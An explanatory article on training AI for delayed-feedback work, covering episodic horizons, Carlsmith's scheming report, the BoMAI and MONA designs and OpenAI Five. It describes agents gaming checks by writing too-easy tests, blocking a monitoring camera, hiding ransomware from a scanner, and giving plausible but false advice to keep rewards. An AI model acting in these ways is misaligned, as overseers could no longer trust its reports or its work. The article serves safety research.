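# Tasks with delayed feedback that resist decomposition into short episodes

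## Episodes, delayed feedback and decomposition

The value of some work becomes clear only long after it is finished. An investor who buys a share of a new company may wait ten years to learn whether the choice was good, and a line of scientific research can seem unproductive for just as long before it succeeds. It is hard to train an AI to do such tasks, because the usual way of training an AI to act depends on feedback. They are especially hard for a family of proposed designs that confine an AI to a short stretch of work and settle its reward before the stretch ends. The designers accept that limit for the sake of safety. How much it reduces the AI's usefulness depends on whether anyone can supply good feedback early, which varies greatly between kinds of work.

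### Reinforcement learning, episodes and horizons

The designs come from reinforcement learning, a group of methods for training a system by reward. The system, called the agent, takes an action, and its environment returns an observation (what the agent can see of the result) and a reward (a number). The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action from what it has observed so far. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect. In chess, the action is a move, the observation is the board after the opponent's reply, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else.

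An episode is a bounded stretch of this interaction, and nothing that happens afterward can change its reward. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, describes the standard form, in which an episode runs until the environment reaches a terminal state, such as checkmate, and a new one then begins from a fresh starting position. Some tasks, such as running a power station, have no natural end, and their usual objective is average reward rather than total reward.

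The horizon is how far ahead, in steps or in time, the rewards reach that training pushes an agent to maximise. The end of the episode caps it. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, can shorten it further by shrinking later rewards. The quantity to maximise from step t onwards is then

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t. With γ at 0.99, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is "myopic". As a rule of thumb the horizon is about 1/(1−γ) steps, so an agent that acts ten times a second with γ at 0.95 looks roughly two seconds ahead.

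The same arithmetic makes discounting a problem for slow work. An agent that makes one decision a day with γ at 0.99 has a horizon of about a hundred days, and a reward ten years away counts for about 10⁻¹⁶ of its undiscounted value. Raising γ to about 0.9997 would extend the horizon to ten years, but someone would still have to wait ten years to find out what reward to give.

A designer may want a short horizon anyway. An agent whose reward depends on next year's events has an incentive to gain influence over those events and over the people who decide its reward. If the reward is final before the agent's actions can affect the outside world, that incentive disappears, because nothing the agent causes there would raise its score. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) builds a theoretical agent around this argument. *MONA*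 (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains agents one step at a time on an overseer's forecast of how useful each step will be. An episodic agent is an AI that chooses its actions only for the reward of the current episode.

### Where an episode really ends

The incentives that training creates can extend past the end of what people call an episode. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AIs might behave well in training in order to gain power later, distinguishes two meanings of the word. The intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit with a reward at the end, such as a game of chess or one conversation with a chatbot. The incentivized episode is the period over which training penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions.

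The length of the incentivized episode depends on how training works. Training makes many small corrections to a model's parameters, and the incentivized episode includes only consequences that have already happened and influenced those corrections. If a training run lasts from 1 January to 1 July, its incentivized episode cannot be longer than six months, whatever its designers call an episode, and may be much shorter.

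Carlsmith uses a daily choice to show how the two can differ. Each day an agent can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent, and the designers have declared each day an episode. If the incentive really covers only that day, training should produce an agent that takes the 1. Krueger and colleagues ran this test in 2020 with simple agents. A basic policy-gradient method, which reinforces whatever actions earned reward within the day, learned to take the 1. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, sometimes learned to give, even when set to ignore all reward from later days. Of the five Q-learning agents whose runs Carlsmith reproduces, two gave almost 90% of the time.

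This seems to happen because an agent that usually gives will usually begin its day with a gift of 10 from the day before, which inflates the average reward recorded for giving. The incentive carried over from one day to the next even though the algorithm was nominally myopic.

Selection outside the main training loop can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keeps only the one that performs best in the last game. This creates some pressure to sacrifice early games for the last one, even though each game is nominally its own episode. Carlsmith expects such pressure to be much weaker than the direct corrections, and acknowledges that the boundary of the incentivized episode is hard to define exactly. He advises developers to examine the details of a training process and run experiments before trusting that its episodes are what they appear to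 be. The safety argument for short episodes depends on the incentivized episode being short, so a short intuitive episode isn't enough.

### Short training and long thinking

A short episode removes one source of long-term goals, but even when the incentive stops where the designers intended, the agent may still develop such goals in other ways. A model rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes could learn the goal of collecting as many as possible in that time, or as many as possible over all time. Both goals can earn the same reward, so training doesn't directly favor the shorter-term one unless the longer-term one leads the model to collect fewer coins within the ten minutes. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has never selected for effects a trillion years away but has still produced some people who care about them.

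An agent trained on short episodes can also have long-range skills. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, yet still produce coherent paragraphs. Similarly, an agent that receives all its reward today can write a ten-year plan if today's reward depends on the quality of the plan.

Carlsmith gives the example of a person who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI proposes a plan, and then further steps as circumstances change. Its reward depends only on the person's immediate reaction to each proposal. If the person can recognise a good next step without being able to invent one, the highest-scoring proposals are the ones that lead towards the billion. The person and the AI therefore carry out a year-long project together, even though the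 AI's horizon is a single proposal.

That story depends on the person's ability to recognise a good step. If the person is easy to convince, the AI will produce plans that look good but do not work. Carlsmith also grants that developers who train directly for long-term results might get better performance. So a short-episode agent may have the foresight that slow work requires, but training it is difficult because the reward has to come from someone or something that can tell today what will turn out well.

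### Length, delay and divisibility

People tend to conflate three independent properties when they call a task "long-horizon". The first is the length of the work, in hours or decisions. The second is the feedback delay, the calendar time between an action and the first outcome that shows whether it was good. The third is how well the task allows decomposition into pieces that workers can each do and check without needing the whole task.

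*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running language-model agents, deals mostly with length. It defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions the task requires, so the term describes the task and not the agent's training. It also requires a task to have a checkable criterion of completion. Its examples are fixing a reported software fault, booking a trip within given constraints and lowering an error rate, all of which can be checked soon after the last step. For such tasks, the survey finds that a single verdict at the end becomes less informative as the number of steps rises, because it does not show which of the many decisions was to blame (the problem of credit assignment). This difficulty comes from length alone and would remain if every verdict were instant.

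Delay causes a different problem by making feedback scarce. A program that checks an answer in one minute can give feedback more than five million times in ten years, each time early enough to improve the next attempt. An investor who waits ten years for an outcome gets feedback only once in that period. Making a thousand investments at once would yield a thousand outcomes, but all of them would arrive too late to correct any of those investments. Carlsmith likewise rejects the idea of training an AI to run a company through many year-long episodes because there is not enough time.

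| Task | Length of the work | Feedback delay | Does it split into checkable pieces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a programming puzzle | Minutes | Seconds | Hardly needs to |
| Putting a 15,000-page proof into a proof checker | 24 days for dozens of AI agents | Almost none | Yes, down to single steps of logic |
| Making a seed investment (an early stake in a very young company) | Days | About ten years | The work does, the outcome does not |
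| Running a research programme | Years | Years, sometimes decades | With difficulty |

The durations for the investment and the research programme are order-of-magnitude estimates, while those for the proof come from a real project. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed AI agents to rewrite the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof is often considered the longest in mathematics. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, count 100 milestones and about two million separate declarations in the result. An agent working on one lemma needs the statements of the others but not their proofs, and it can quickly check whether its own proof is correct. A very large job can therefore suit short episodes.

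The seed investment is nearly the opposite case. The work would fit easily into a single episode. It can also be divided into reading the accounts, interviewing the founders and estimating the market, and a colleague could check each part for mistakes the same afternoon. But none of those checks would show whether the company will succeed. Dividing the work further would only add more checks of the same kind, and the outcome would take just as long to arrive.

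A research programme has both problems, and its pieces also can't be listed in advance, because what the team should do in its second year depends on what it found in the first. Some pieces, such as a calculation or a single experiment, can be checked promptly, but there is usually no prompt way to check whether the question was worth asking.

### Three ways round a delay

If the outcome will come too late to serve as a reward, someone can judge the work early. Carlsmith describes the ideal case, in which a supervisor perfectly forecasts how many gold coins an action will eventually bring and immediately rewards the model on that basis. Training would then apply the same corrections as if it had waited for the coins. Carlsmith still does not count this as a longer incentivized episode, because the reward depends on the forecast rather than on the actual outcome. This appeals to designers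 of episodic agents because the forecast can cover years while the agent's own horizon stays short.

Real supervisors forecast badly, so the model may learn to please the supervisor instead of producing the result. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not want. The forecast may also be too coarse. A manager might see that a strategy will make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it will do to others. Carlsmith notes that a reward given after the three years could have taken that harm into account. The manager's forecasts also need to be tested against outcomes, which means waiting for those outcomes unless there are old forecasts to score.

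Decomposition avoids the wait by giving each piece its own check, and it works to the extent that the checks on the pieces add up to a check on the whole. A formal proof is correct if every step is valid, but a business plan can fail even when every part is sound, for example because a competitor moved first. Chen and colleagues find that researchers commonly respond to long tasks by creating step-by-step signals of progress, both to train agents and to evaluate them. They warn that the training and evaluation signals may share the same assumptions about what progress is. If so, an agent could score well on both without getting closer to the goal. People would soon catch the mistake if the final result arrived the same day, but with a ten-year delay they might keep building on it until the result came in.

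The remaining route is to learn from outcomes that are available without waiting, either in simulations or in historical records. A simulation can run a company through ten years in a minute. For companies that sought funding in 2010, the results are already known, so an agent can earn reward for picking the proposals from those that did well. Both sources have gaps in the areas that matter most for slow work. A simulation contains only what its builders put in, and an agent trained in it can earn reward by exploiting their errors. Records cover only the choices people made, so they do not show how an unfunded company would have done with funding, or how customers would have reacted to a strategy nobody tried.

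The two sources also differ in how well they fit the safety argument. Episodes can stay short when an agent trains on records, because nothing it does now can change what happened to the companies of 2010. Ten simulated years make a long episode, even if the simulation runs quickly, because the agent takes many steps. Carlsmith suspects that longer episodes make a model somewhat more likely to develop goals that outlast the episode, because it gets more practice reasoning about distant consequences, though Carlsmith describes part of the case as a hazy intuition. If this also holds for simulated time, a designer who trains an agent on simulated decades loses some of the safety that short episodes were meant to provide.

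## Two AI designs that reward a plan before its results are known

Of the ways to handle delayed feedback, judging work early best suits short episodes, and two published designs rely on it. BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) is a theoretical agent whose episode is a conversation in a sealed room. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a method for training real models in which the agent learns from the reward for one step at a time. In both designs, someone scores a proposal before anyone has tried it, so the designs' usefulness for tasks with delayed results depends on how well the score predicts those results.

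### BoMAI's sealed room

Cohen and colleagues published BoMAI in 2020 and extended it in 2021. The agent runs on a computer in a room with a human operator. It prints text to a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. While the door is shut, no information can leave the room. The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button, which ends the episode before the door opens and gives the agent a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Each episode also has a time limit.

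At step j of an episode with m steps, numbered from 0, the agent chooses its actions to maximise

V = E[r_j + r_{j+1} + … + r_{m−1}]

This is the total reward the agent can expect over the rest of the episode, according to its world-model (the description of the world that it currently finds most probable). The total excludes rewards from later episodes, and the door keeps the agent from affecting the outside world until every reward in the total is final.

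The agent also has to believe this, and it learns its world-model from experience. Suppose that in one world-model the reward is the number the operator types, and in another it is the number in the computer's memory. Both fit past experience equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. An agent using the second might expect to gain by tricking the operator into setting off tampering after leaving the room. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise world-models for the memory they use during an episode. A world-model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that tracks outside events, so it starts with an advantage.

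The paper's theorems about ability involve a second person, the mentor, who sometimes chooses the agent's actions for a whole episode. The more the agent expects to learn from this, the more likely the mentor is to take over. Cohen and colleagues prove three things:

- The probability that the mentor takes over shrinks towards zero.
- The agent's predictions converge on the truth, both for its own behavior and for the mentor's.
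- The agent's expected reward per episode eventually at least matches what the mentor would earn.

The proofs assume that the agent initially assigns some probability to the true description of the world and to the mentor's true policy. To meet that condition, the agent would have to consider a vast number of possible worlds, and the paper calls the design "wildly intractable".

Under the safety theorem, if the penalty on memory is severe enough, the agent will very probably eventually settle permanently on world-models in which its actions cannot affect the current episode's reward by way of the outside world. The theorem assumes that any accurate world-model without that property needs more memory than the true one. As preliminary evidence for this assumption, Cohen and colleagues compared ten simulated control tasks and found that successful agents for larger environments tended to use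 wider neural networks. The theorems describe the long run, and the paper offers only informal arguments about the agent's behavior before then.

In these results, the agent's reward is eventually at least as high as the reward a human mentor would earn from the same operator. For slow work, whether the agent's proposals also work as well as the mentor's is a separate question that depends on the operator.

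### Late results as information

The reward sum resets with each episode, but the agent keeps its memory. Its world-model draws on the whole history of earlier episodes, including everything operators have typed, so outcomes that arrive after an episode ends can still inform later episodes.

Cohen and colleagues mention the task of proposing a promising research agenda, which they say a human must score. Suppose an operator reads such an agenda, gives it a score of 0.7 and leaves. A team follows the agenda for three years. The operator then returns, starts a new episode and types in what the team found. The agent revises its world-model, and its next proposal can draw on those results. The 0.7 doesn't change, so the agent had no reason during the first episode to care what the team would find.

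Cohen and colleagues expect this kind of learning to make the agent far better than its mentor. They argue that, with enough data relevant to cancer, the agent would learn to predict the effects of treatments and could propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor was poor at studying cancer. But the agent uses whatever it learns to raise its score. If a proposal that will fail would impress the operator more than one that will work, a better world-model helps the agent recognize this and offer the one that will fail.

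### Convincing answers and correct ones

In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen (2019) presented an early version of the design to readers of an AI safety forum and offered cash prizes for criticism. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who won one of the prizes, objected that the system seems limited to questions whose answers the operator can correctly evaluate within a single episode. On any other question, he argued, it would give whatever answer sounded best. In Dai's example, the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether to seek emergency treatment. The agent will say no even if the true answer is yes, because a yes would send the operator out of the room and end the rewards.

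Cohen accepted the restriction. An operator can reward the agent's answer to a difficult question only for seeming plausible, not for being true.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, similarly argued that people who rely on answers that merely look good would quickly fall behind competitors whose AI advisers have fewer restrictions.

One of Cohen's replies was that some tasks need no human judge. For example, a machine could use the agent's text as the recipe for a protein, make the protein, measure some property of it and set the reward based on the result. This helps only if the measurement can be finished within the episode.

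For other tasks, Cohen proposed repeating the process over several episodes. An eminent cancer researcher asks the agent for a research proposal, tests it, and comes back having learned something even if the proposal was worthless. As the researcher becomes harder to fool, a merely plausible proposal becomes less likely to score highly and a correct one more likely. A team can also use one episode to get a proposal and the next to get the best argument that it will fail. Cohen claimed more broadly that people can survive the mistakes of an agent with no ambitions outside the room, so they can keep adjusting the set-up until it gives good answers.

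Dai did not think two episodes would settle much, because the argument against the proposal is also designed to sound good. The team would then need an argument against that argument, and so on, in a tree of replies that grows exponentially. Cohen agreed that the tree would grow this way, and the 2021 paper suggests putting two agents in the room to argue opposite sides, with the operator as judge. Dai also worried that an agent rewarded for pleasing its operator might persuade the operator of appealing but harmful ideas, which the operator would then take out of the room. Dai and Cohen never fully agreed on whether repeated adjustment would be enough.

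The feedback delay weakens Cohen's reply further. If each test of a cancer proposal takes five years, eight rounds of learning take forty years. Arguments inside the room are much faster, but they can't reveal every fault, because some proposals fail for reasons that nobody knows until someone tries them.

### The log of resolved events

Another of Cohen's replies is more promising for slow work because it changes the agent's goal. In this variant of BoMAI, which Cohen and colleagues describe at the end of their paper, the operator gives no reward. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of an event and enters a credence p, the probability they assign to the event. The agent aims to make that credence accurate, and it scores log(p) if the event happens and log(1−p) if it doesn't.

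The event may not resolve for years, so the agent can't wait for the score. Instead it uses a log of events from earlier episodes and their outcomes to predict how the new event will resolve. It then picks the words that give the operator's credence the best expected score against that prediction. A flattering but false account of a plan now lowers the expected score, provided the agent's prediction is good.

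Cohen and colleagues also have to stop the agent from trying to tamper with the log, so they make it predict future entries as a plain sequence that its actions cannot influence. The agent then sees nothing to gain from interfering. They also keep the room, because without it the agent would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with something better at prediction.

An earlier sketch of this idea in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* shows how easily the scoring can go wrong. If the test questions ask whether various compounds will suppress a certain protein, and most will not, a crude scoring rule rewards the agent for telling the operator to answer no every time. If the test questions are unrelated to the operator's question, the agent might respond to a question about cancer by teaching economics, because that would improve the operator's predictions more. Cohen did not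 express much confidence in the sketch.

The log does not remove the delay either. An event that takes ten years to resolve adds nothing to the log until then, so the agent has to extrapolate from events that resolved sooner. Like other records, the log covers only plans that somebody carried out.

### MONA and approval for single steps

Farquhar and colleagues do without the sealed room. A MONA agent acts in its environment step after step and sees what happens, and the restriction is in its training. In state s, MONA trains the agent to choose the action a that maximises

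r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The immediate reward and approval for the next action don't count towards the current one, so the agent has no incentive to use its current action to set up a high reward later.

In an example from the paper, a developer trains an agent to make a profit using a computer, and the agent discovers that it can send out ransomware. A scanner checks all outgoing code. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it, because this leads to profit later. Under MONA, the agent gets no reward for compressing the code unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

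According to one of the paper's theorems, an agent that optimises one step at a time behaves optimally over the whole task if the approval equals the true expected value of continuing in the best possible way. According to another, the agent does at least as well as a given expert if the approval equals the expected value of continuing as that expert would. The first theorem formalises Carlsmith's ideal case, in which the supervisor forecasts perfectly.

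A designer can also let the agent look a little further ahead. In the M-step version, an action at step i aims to maximise

E[r^I_i + γ·r^I_{i+1} + … + γ^M·r^I_{i+M} + r^A_{i+M+1}]

The agent plans for the rewards of the next M steps and uses the overseer's approval in place of later rewards. As M grows, this approaches ordinary reinforcement learning, usually with better performance and more room for reward hacking. But a larger M can also worsen performance. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends with a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91, because the best path over two steps turns out badly on the third.

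### Six ways to construct the approval

The approval can come from several sources, which Farquhar and colleagues list in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer works out how they would finish the task themselves, and approves of actions that would help them do it.
2. The overseer forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent goes on to do.
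3. The overseer passes the forecasting to a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a realistic simulator or in the real environment, and bases the approval on the reward they get.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases the approval on what happens there.
6. The overseer lets the agent finish the task in the real environment and calculates the approval from the final reward. This is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name.

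The first method limits the agent to plans that the overseer could complete. The second requires only that the overseer recognise a good plan, which is usually easier than producing one, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases. The third can draw on far more knowledge, but the predictor may have interests of its own. For example, traders who notice that a plan will score well through a hidden trick can bid up its price without revealing the trick.

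The first three methods don't need the outcome, so they work however long the delay is, though they can still be slow and expensive. Farquhar and colleagues would allow an entire research project just to judge one action, as long as nobody looks at what the action led to. The last method requires waiting for the outcome. A surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome, shortens the wait, but the approval still depends on what the agent caused. That dependence is risky. In one of the paper's experiments, reward hacking returned when the researchers computed the approval from outcomes.

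### Experiments with easy tests and a blocked camera

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on short programming problems in two steps. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a program that did not yet exist. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. In the second, the model wrote the program, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed. The model can therefore cheat by writing correct tests that are too easy. For example, if the program should find the largest number in a list, almost any program will pass a test whose list has only one number.

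The model learned to cheat in this way under ordinary reinforcement learning. Its reward rose while its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the reward was lower but the programs were better. Both versions used the same scores and differed only in whether the program's reward could influence how the model learned to write tests. The result held across ten training runs of each kind.

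The approval in this experiment was crude because it ignored coverage, but it was still good enough. The experiment shows that MONA can remove an incentive to cheat. However, the task took only two steps, so the experiment leaves open how well an overseer can forecast results that are years away. MONA also did not prevent cheating within a single step. The model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, although a penalty on long programs made this less rewarding.

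Camera Dropbox, a small simulated world, allowed longer sequences. The agent moves around a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 on every step that doesn't push one in. The designers want it to push in only one box. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box, then push both into the hole.

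Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval from a policy that already solved the task as intended, and added random noise to imitate a worse overseer. With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in a single box, as intended. With longer horizons, it increasingly learned to block the camera. When the approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though some horizons gave good performance without hacking even with a lot of noise. Without any approval, it needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all. A poor forecast can therefore lead a designer to use the longer horizons that MONA was supposed to avoid.

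Nobody knows the solution to a real ten-year project in advance, so approval can't be computed from it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval with one learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behavior, another estimated how likely it was to belong to a hack, and the agent's reward was the first estimate minus the second. The agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time with exact approval and 11.9% of the time with the best learned approval. Neither agent blocked the camera to score twice, a hack that ordinary reinforcement learning led to 91.5% of the time.

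The comparison is very uneven. The figure for ideal approval comes from the original researchers' published runs of about a million training steps, while Heath's agent had 1,536, and most of Heath's settings were run only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The low score of Heath's agent may reflect poor approval, too little training or both, so it doesn't show how much performance is lost by using learned approval instead of ideal approval.

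### Move 37 and the plans nobody would approve

Farquhar and colleagues use a move in the board game Go to explain what MONA gives up. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to expert observers, and people understood that it was brilliant only after the game. AlphaGo could learn such moves because its training rewarded it for winning, whatever anyone thought of the individual moves. An overseer scoring each move by how promising it looked would have rated this one poorly, so it would have been difficult or impossible for a MONA agent to learn.

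An agent trained with MONA can still propose plans its overseer would never have thought of, as in Carlsmith's example of the billion dollars. It loses only the plans whose merit the overseer can't see even after hearing them. In slow work, these may include some of the most valuable ones, such as an unfashionable line of research or a company that most investors turn down. How much is lost depends on how well experts can judge such ideas in advance.

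Farquhar and colleagues accept the loss because a plan that makes no sense to the overseer may also be a hack that nobody has noticed. The rules of Go define exactly who has won, so a baffling strategy that wins must be good. Success in business is much harder to define, so a baffling strategy with excellent figures might be brilliant or fraudulent. In early 2025 the researchers thought the systems of the time did not need MONA, since people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They meant it for much more capable systems that could evade such checks.

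### Ngo's objection to myopic training

Even training with a perfectly short horizon may produce an agent with long-term plans. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's essay *Arguments against Myopic Training* (2020) for the concern that a model can learn to pursue goals through its own reasoning while it works. If developers give a model a lasting character, that character may lead it to carry out multi-step hacks that its training never directly encouraged. Carlsmith's point about gold coins was similar.

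Farquhar and colleagues largely concede this. They claim only that MONA removes the incentive that training would otherwise create. They acknowledge that an agent might take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look good in itself, and only then discover how to exploit it. They think this is much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks. They argue that it is hard to find a long-term plan that produces good-looking but bad results, and that an agent is very unlikely to do so without planning for it.

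That answer addresses accidental hacks better than it addresses Ngo's concern about an agent that does plan. This concern matters more for slow work than for the paper's experiments. To propose a good ten-year research programme, a model has to reason about distant consequences whatever its training horizon, so it has the skills it would need to pursue a long-term goal of its own.

### Choosing between two plans

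The source of the reward can determine which plan an agent proposes. Suppose two business plans would each take ten years and be worth the same if they succeeded. The operator thinks Plan X has an 80% chance of success, but its real chance is 10%. The operator thinks Plan Y has a 40% chance, and its real chance is 30%. The reward for each plan is its estimated or observed success rate.

| Source of the reward | Plan X | Plan Y | Plan selected | Wait for the reward |
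|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own forecast | 0.80 | 0.40 | X | None |
| A better forecaster who is still badly wrong about X | 0.35 | 0.38 | Y | Days or weeks |
| A perfect forecast | 0.10 | 0.30 | Y | None, if anyone could make one |
| Real results, averaged over many attempts | 0.10 | 0.30 | Y | Ten years |

The standard version of BoMAI selects X, and so does MONA when its approval comes from this operator. This choice cuts the real chance of success from 30% to 10%. The agent selects X even if it has worked out that X will probably fail, because its reward depends on the operator's opinion. Having more plans to choose from can make matters worse, because an agent that compares thousands of them for the highest score will tend to find the ones the operator overrates most.

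The better forecaster estimates X's chance at more than three times its real value and still selects Y, because only the order of the two scores matters here. Early judgement can therefore be quite inaccurate and still work, as long as its errors don't rank a worse plan above a better one.

Real results favor the right plan on average, but a single attempt at each is weak evidence because both would usually fail. It would take about thirty attempts at each for the expected gap between them to be twice the typical error from chance. Even if all sixty attempts started at once, each result would take just as long to arrive.

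In the M-step version, the overseer's approval depends partly on results and partly on forecasts. Suppose the agent's horizon covers the first year, and X usually runs into visible trouble by then. The overseer now sees that trouble before giving the approval. If the estimate for X falls below the estimate for Y, the agent learns to choose Y, and the feedback takes one year instead of ten. But the agent also gains a reason to make the first year look good, for instance by hiding the trouble.

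In the variant with the log, the agent doesn't choose a plan at all. It chooses what to tell the operator. Suppose that it has learned the true chances from the log, and that the operator will be asked about one of the two plans. If the operator's credence in X stays at 80%, the agent's expected score on that question, using natural logarithms, is

0.1·log(0.8) + 0.9·log(0.2) ≈ −1.47

If the agent persuades the operator to lower the credence in X to 10%, the expected score rises to about −0.33. Correcting the credence in Y from 40% to 30% would improve the score on Y by only about 0.02. The agent therefore does best by explaining what is wrong with X, and the operator picks Y, which now has a 40% chance in the operator's view against 10% for X. This depends on the log already containing enough resolved plans like X to show how often they fail. If such plans always take ten years, the log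 will have no resolved examples for the first ten years.

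## Learning from an outcome that comes thousands of decisions later

BoMAI and MONA avoid waiting for a result by having someone score the plan early. Ordinary reinforcement learning waits for the result and then works out which decisions deserve the credit. It can do this over very long sequences. In April 2019, OpenAI's system OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, in which a match takes about 20,000 decisions.

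### Twenty thousand decisions a match

Two teams of five play Dota 2. Each player controls a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that chose an action for each hero every 0.133 seconds of a match lasting about 45 minutes. By comparison, a game of chess usually takes about 80 moves and a game of Go about 150.

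Suppose a hero spends the fifth minute of a game collecting gold instead of joining a fight, and the team wins 40 minutes later. The credit assignment problem is to work out how much that choice contributed to the win, compared with thousands of later choices and any mistakes by the opponents.

Discounting is a crude solution because it credits an outcome mainly to recent decisions. With a discount factor γ of 0.999 per step, a reward 10,000 steps away counts for 0.999^10,000, or about 0.000045, of its full value. The horizon is usually defined as 1/(1−γ) steps, which can be converted to game time at 0.133 seconds per decision. Berner and colleagues lengthened it from 60 to 840 seconds during training. The table shows how much a win 45 minutes away counts at different horizons.

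| Horizon | γ | Weight of a win 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 180 seconds | 0.9993 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 360 seconds | 0.9996 | 0.0006 |
| 840 seconds | 0.9998 | 0.04 |
| 1 hour | 0.99996 | 0.47 |

To see whether the longer horizons helped, the researchers took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training with several different horizons. Agents with longer horizons won more often against the version they had started from, up to the longest horizons tested (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank. The final increase to 840 seconds was probably unnecessary. A second agent, trained from scratch after the match against the champions, overtook OpenAI Five with a horizon that never exceeded 360 seconds.

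At 360 seconds, a distant win has almost no weight. The agent could still learn because most of its rewards came much sooner. Its designers gave it small rewards for things that knowledgeable players consider good, such as collecting gold and destroying towers. This early judgement worked because the team already knew a lot about what leads to a win.

The researchers also tried a small run without this help, rewarding the agent only for the final result and using a one-hour horizon. The agent learned much more slowly, but it eventually beat a hand-written program consistently. An agent can therefore learn to play from the final result alone, given enough matches.

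OpenAI (2019) reported that OpenAI Five accumulated about 45,000 years of experience over ten months by playing against copies of itself. That is equivalent to roughly half a billion 45-minute matches. The company acknowledged that collecting so much experience can be impractical outside a simulation.

### Why a single result is a noisy signal

OpenAI Five learned by a policy-gradient method. In their simplest form, these methods adjust the policy's parameters in the direction

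∇J = E[ Σ_t G_t · ∇log π(a_t | s_t) ]

Here J is the expected total reward, π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gives to action a_t in state s_t, and G_t is the reward that followed. ∇log π is the change in the parameters that makes the action more likely. Each action therefore becomes more likely in proportion to the reward that came after it. Algorithms usually subtract an average reward first, so that worse-than-average results make actions less likely.

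If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, G_t is the same for all 20,000 decisions. Training therefore reinforces every decision in a win and discourages every decision in a loss, whether or not the decision was good. Over many matches these errors tend to cancel, because good decisions occur slightly more often in wins than in losses.

A standard calculation shows how many runs this can take. Suppose an agent has two options at some point in a task. One leads to success 50% of the time and the other 52%. To detect the difference from final results alone, the number of runs needed for each option is

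n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50×0.50 + 0.52×0.48) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the options are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Because the difference is squared, halving it to one percentage point quadruples the requirement to about 39,000 runs per option.

OpenAI Five generated the equivalent of 19,600 matches in about ten minutes at its average rate, but nobody could run 19,600 comparable five-year research programmes to settle one choice.

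The calculation treats the decision in isolation. Real training does better when the agent can recognise similar situations and pool what it learned from them, or when events before the end show how the task is going.

### Predicting the result along the way

Temporal-difference learning uses those earlier signs. It trains a second model, the critic, to estimate the value V(s), which is the total future reward the agent can expect from state s. The credit for a step depends on how the estimate changes:

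δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

If the only reward is 1 for an eventual win, and γ is 1, then δ_t is the change in the estimated chance of winning. A decision that raises the estimate from 50% to 60% immediately gets a δ_t of 0.10, even if the team later loses.

The critic learns partly from its own later predictions. Berner and colleagues trained a separate predictor of the winner in this way, which makes the process easy to follow:

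1. They cut each match into segments of about 30 seconds.
2. For the last segment, the predictor's target was the actual result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.
3. For every earlier segment, the target was the predictor's own estimate at the end of that segment.

At first, only the predictions near the end of a match improve. In later matches, these predictions serve as targets for the segments just before them, and the improvement gradually spreads back to the opening minutes. In the first match against the champions, the estimate fell about 5 minutes in, when OpenAI Five lost several heroes. It reached 95% at around 18 minutes, 20 minutes before OpenAI Five won.

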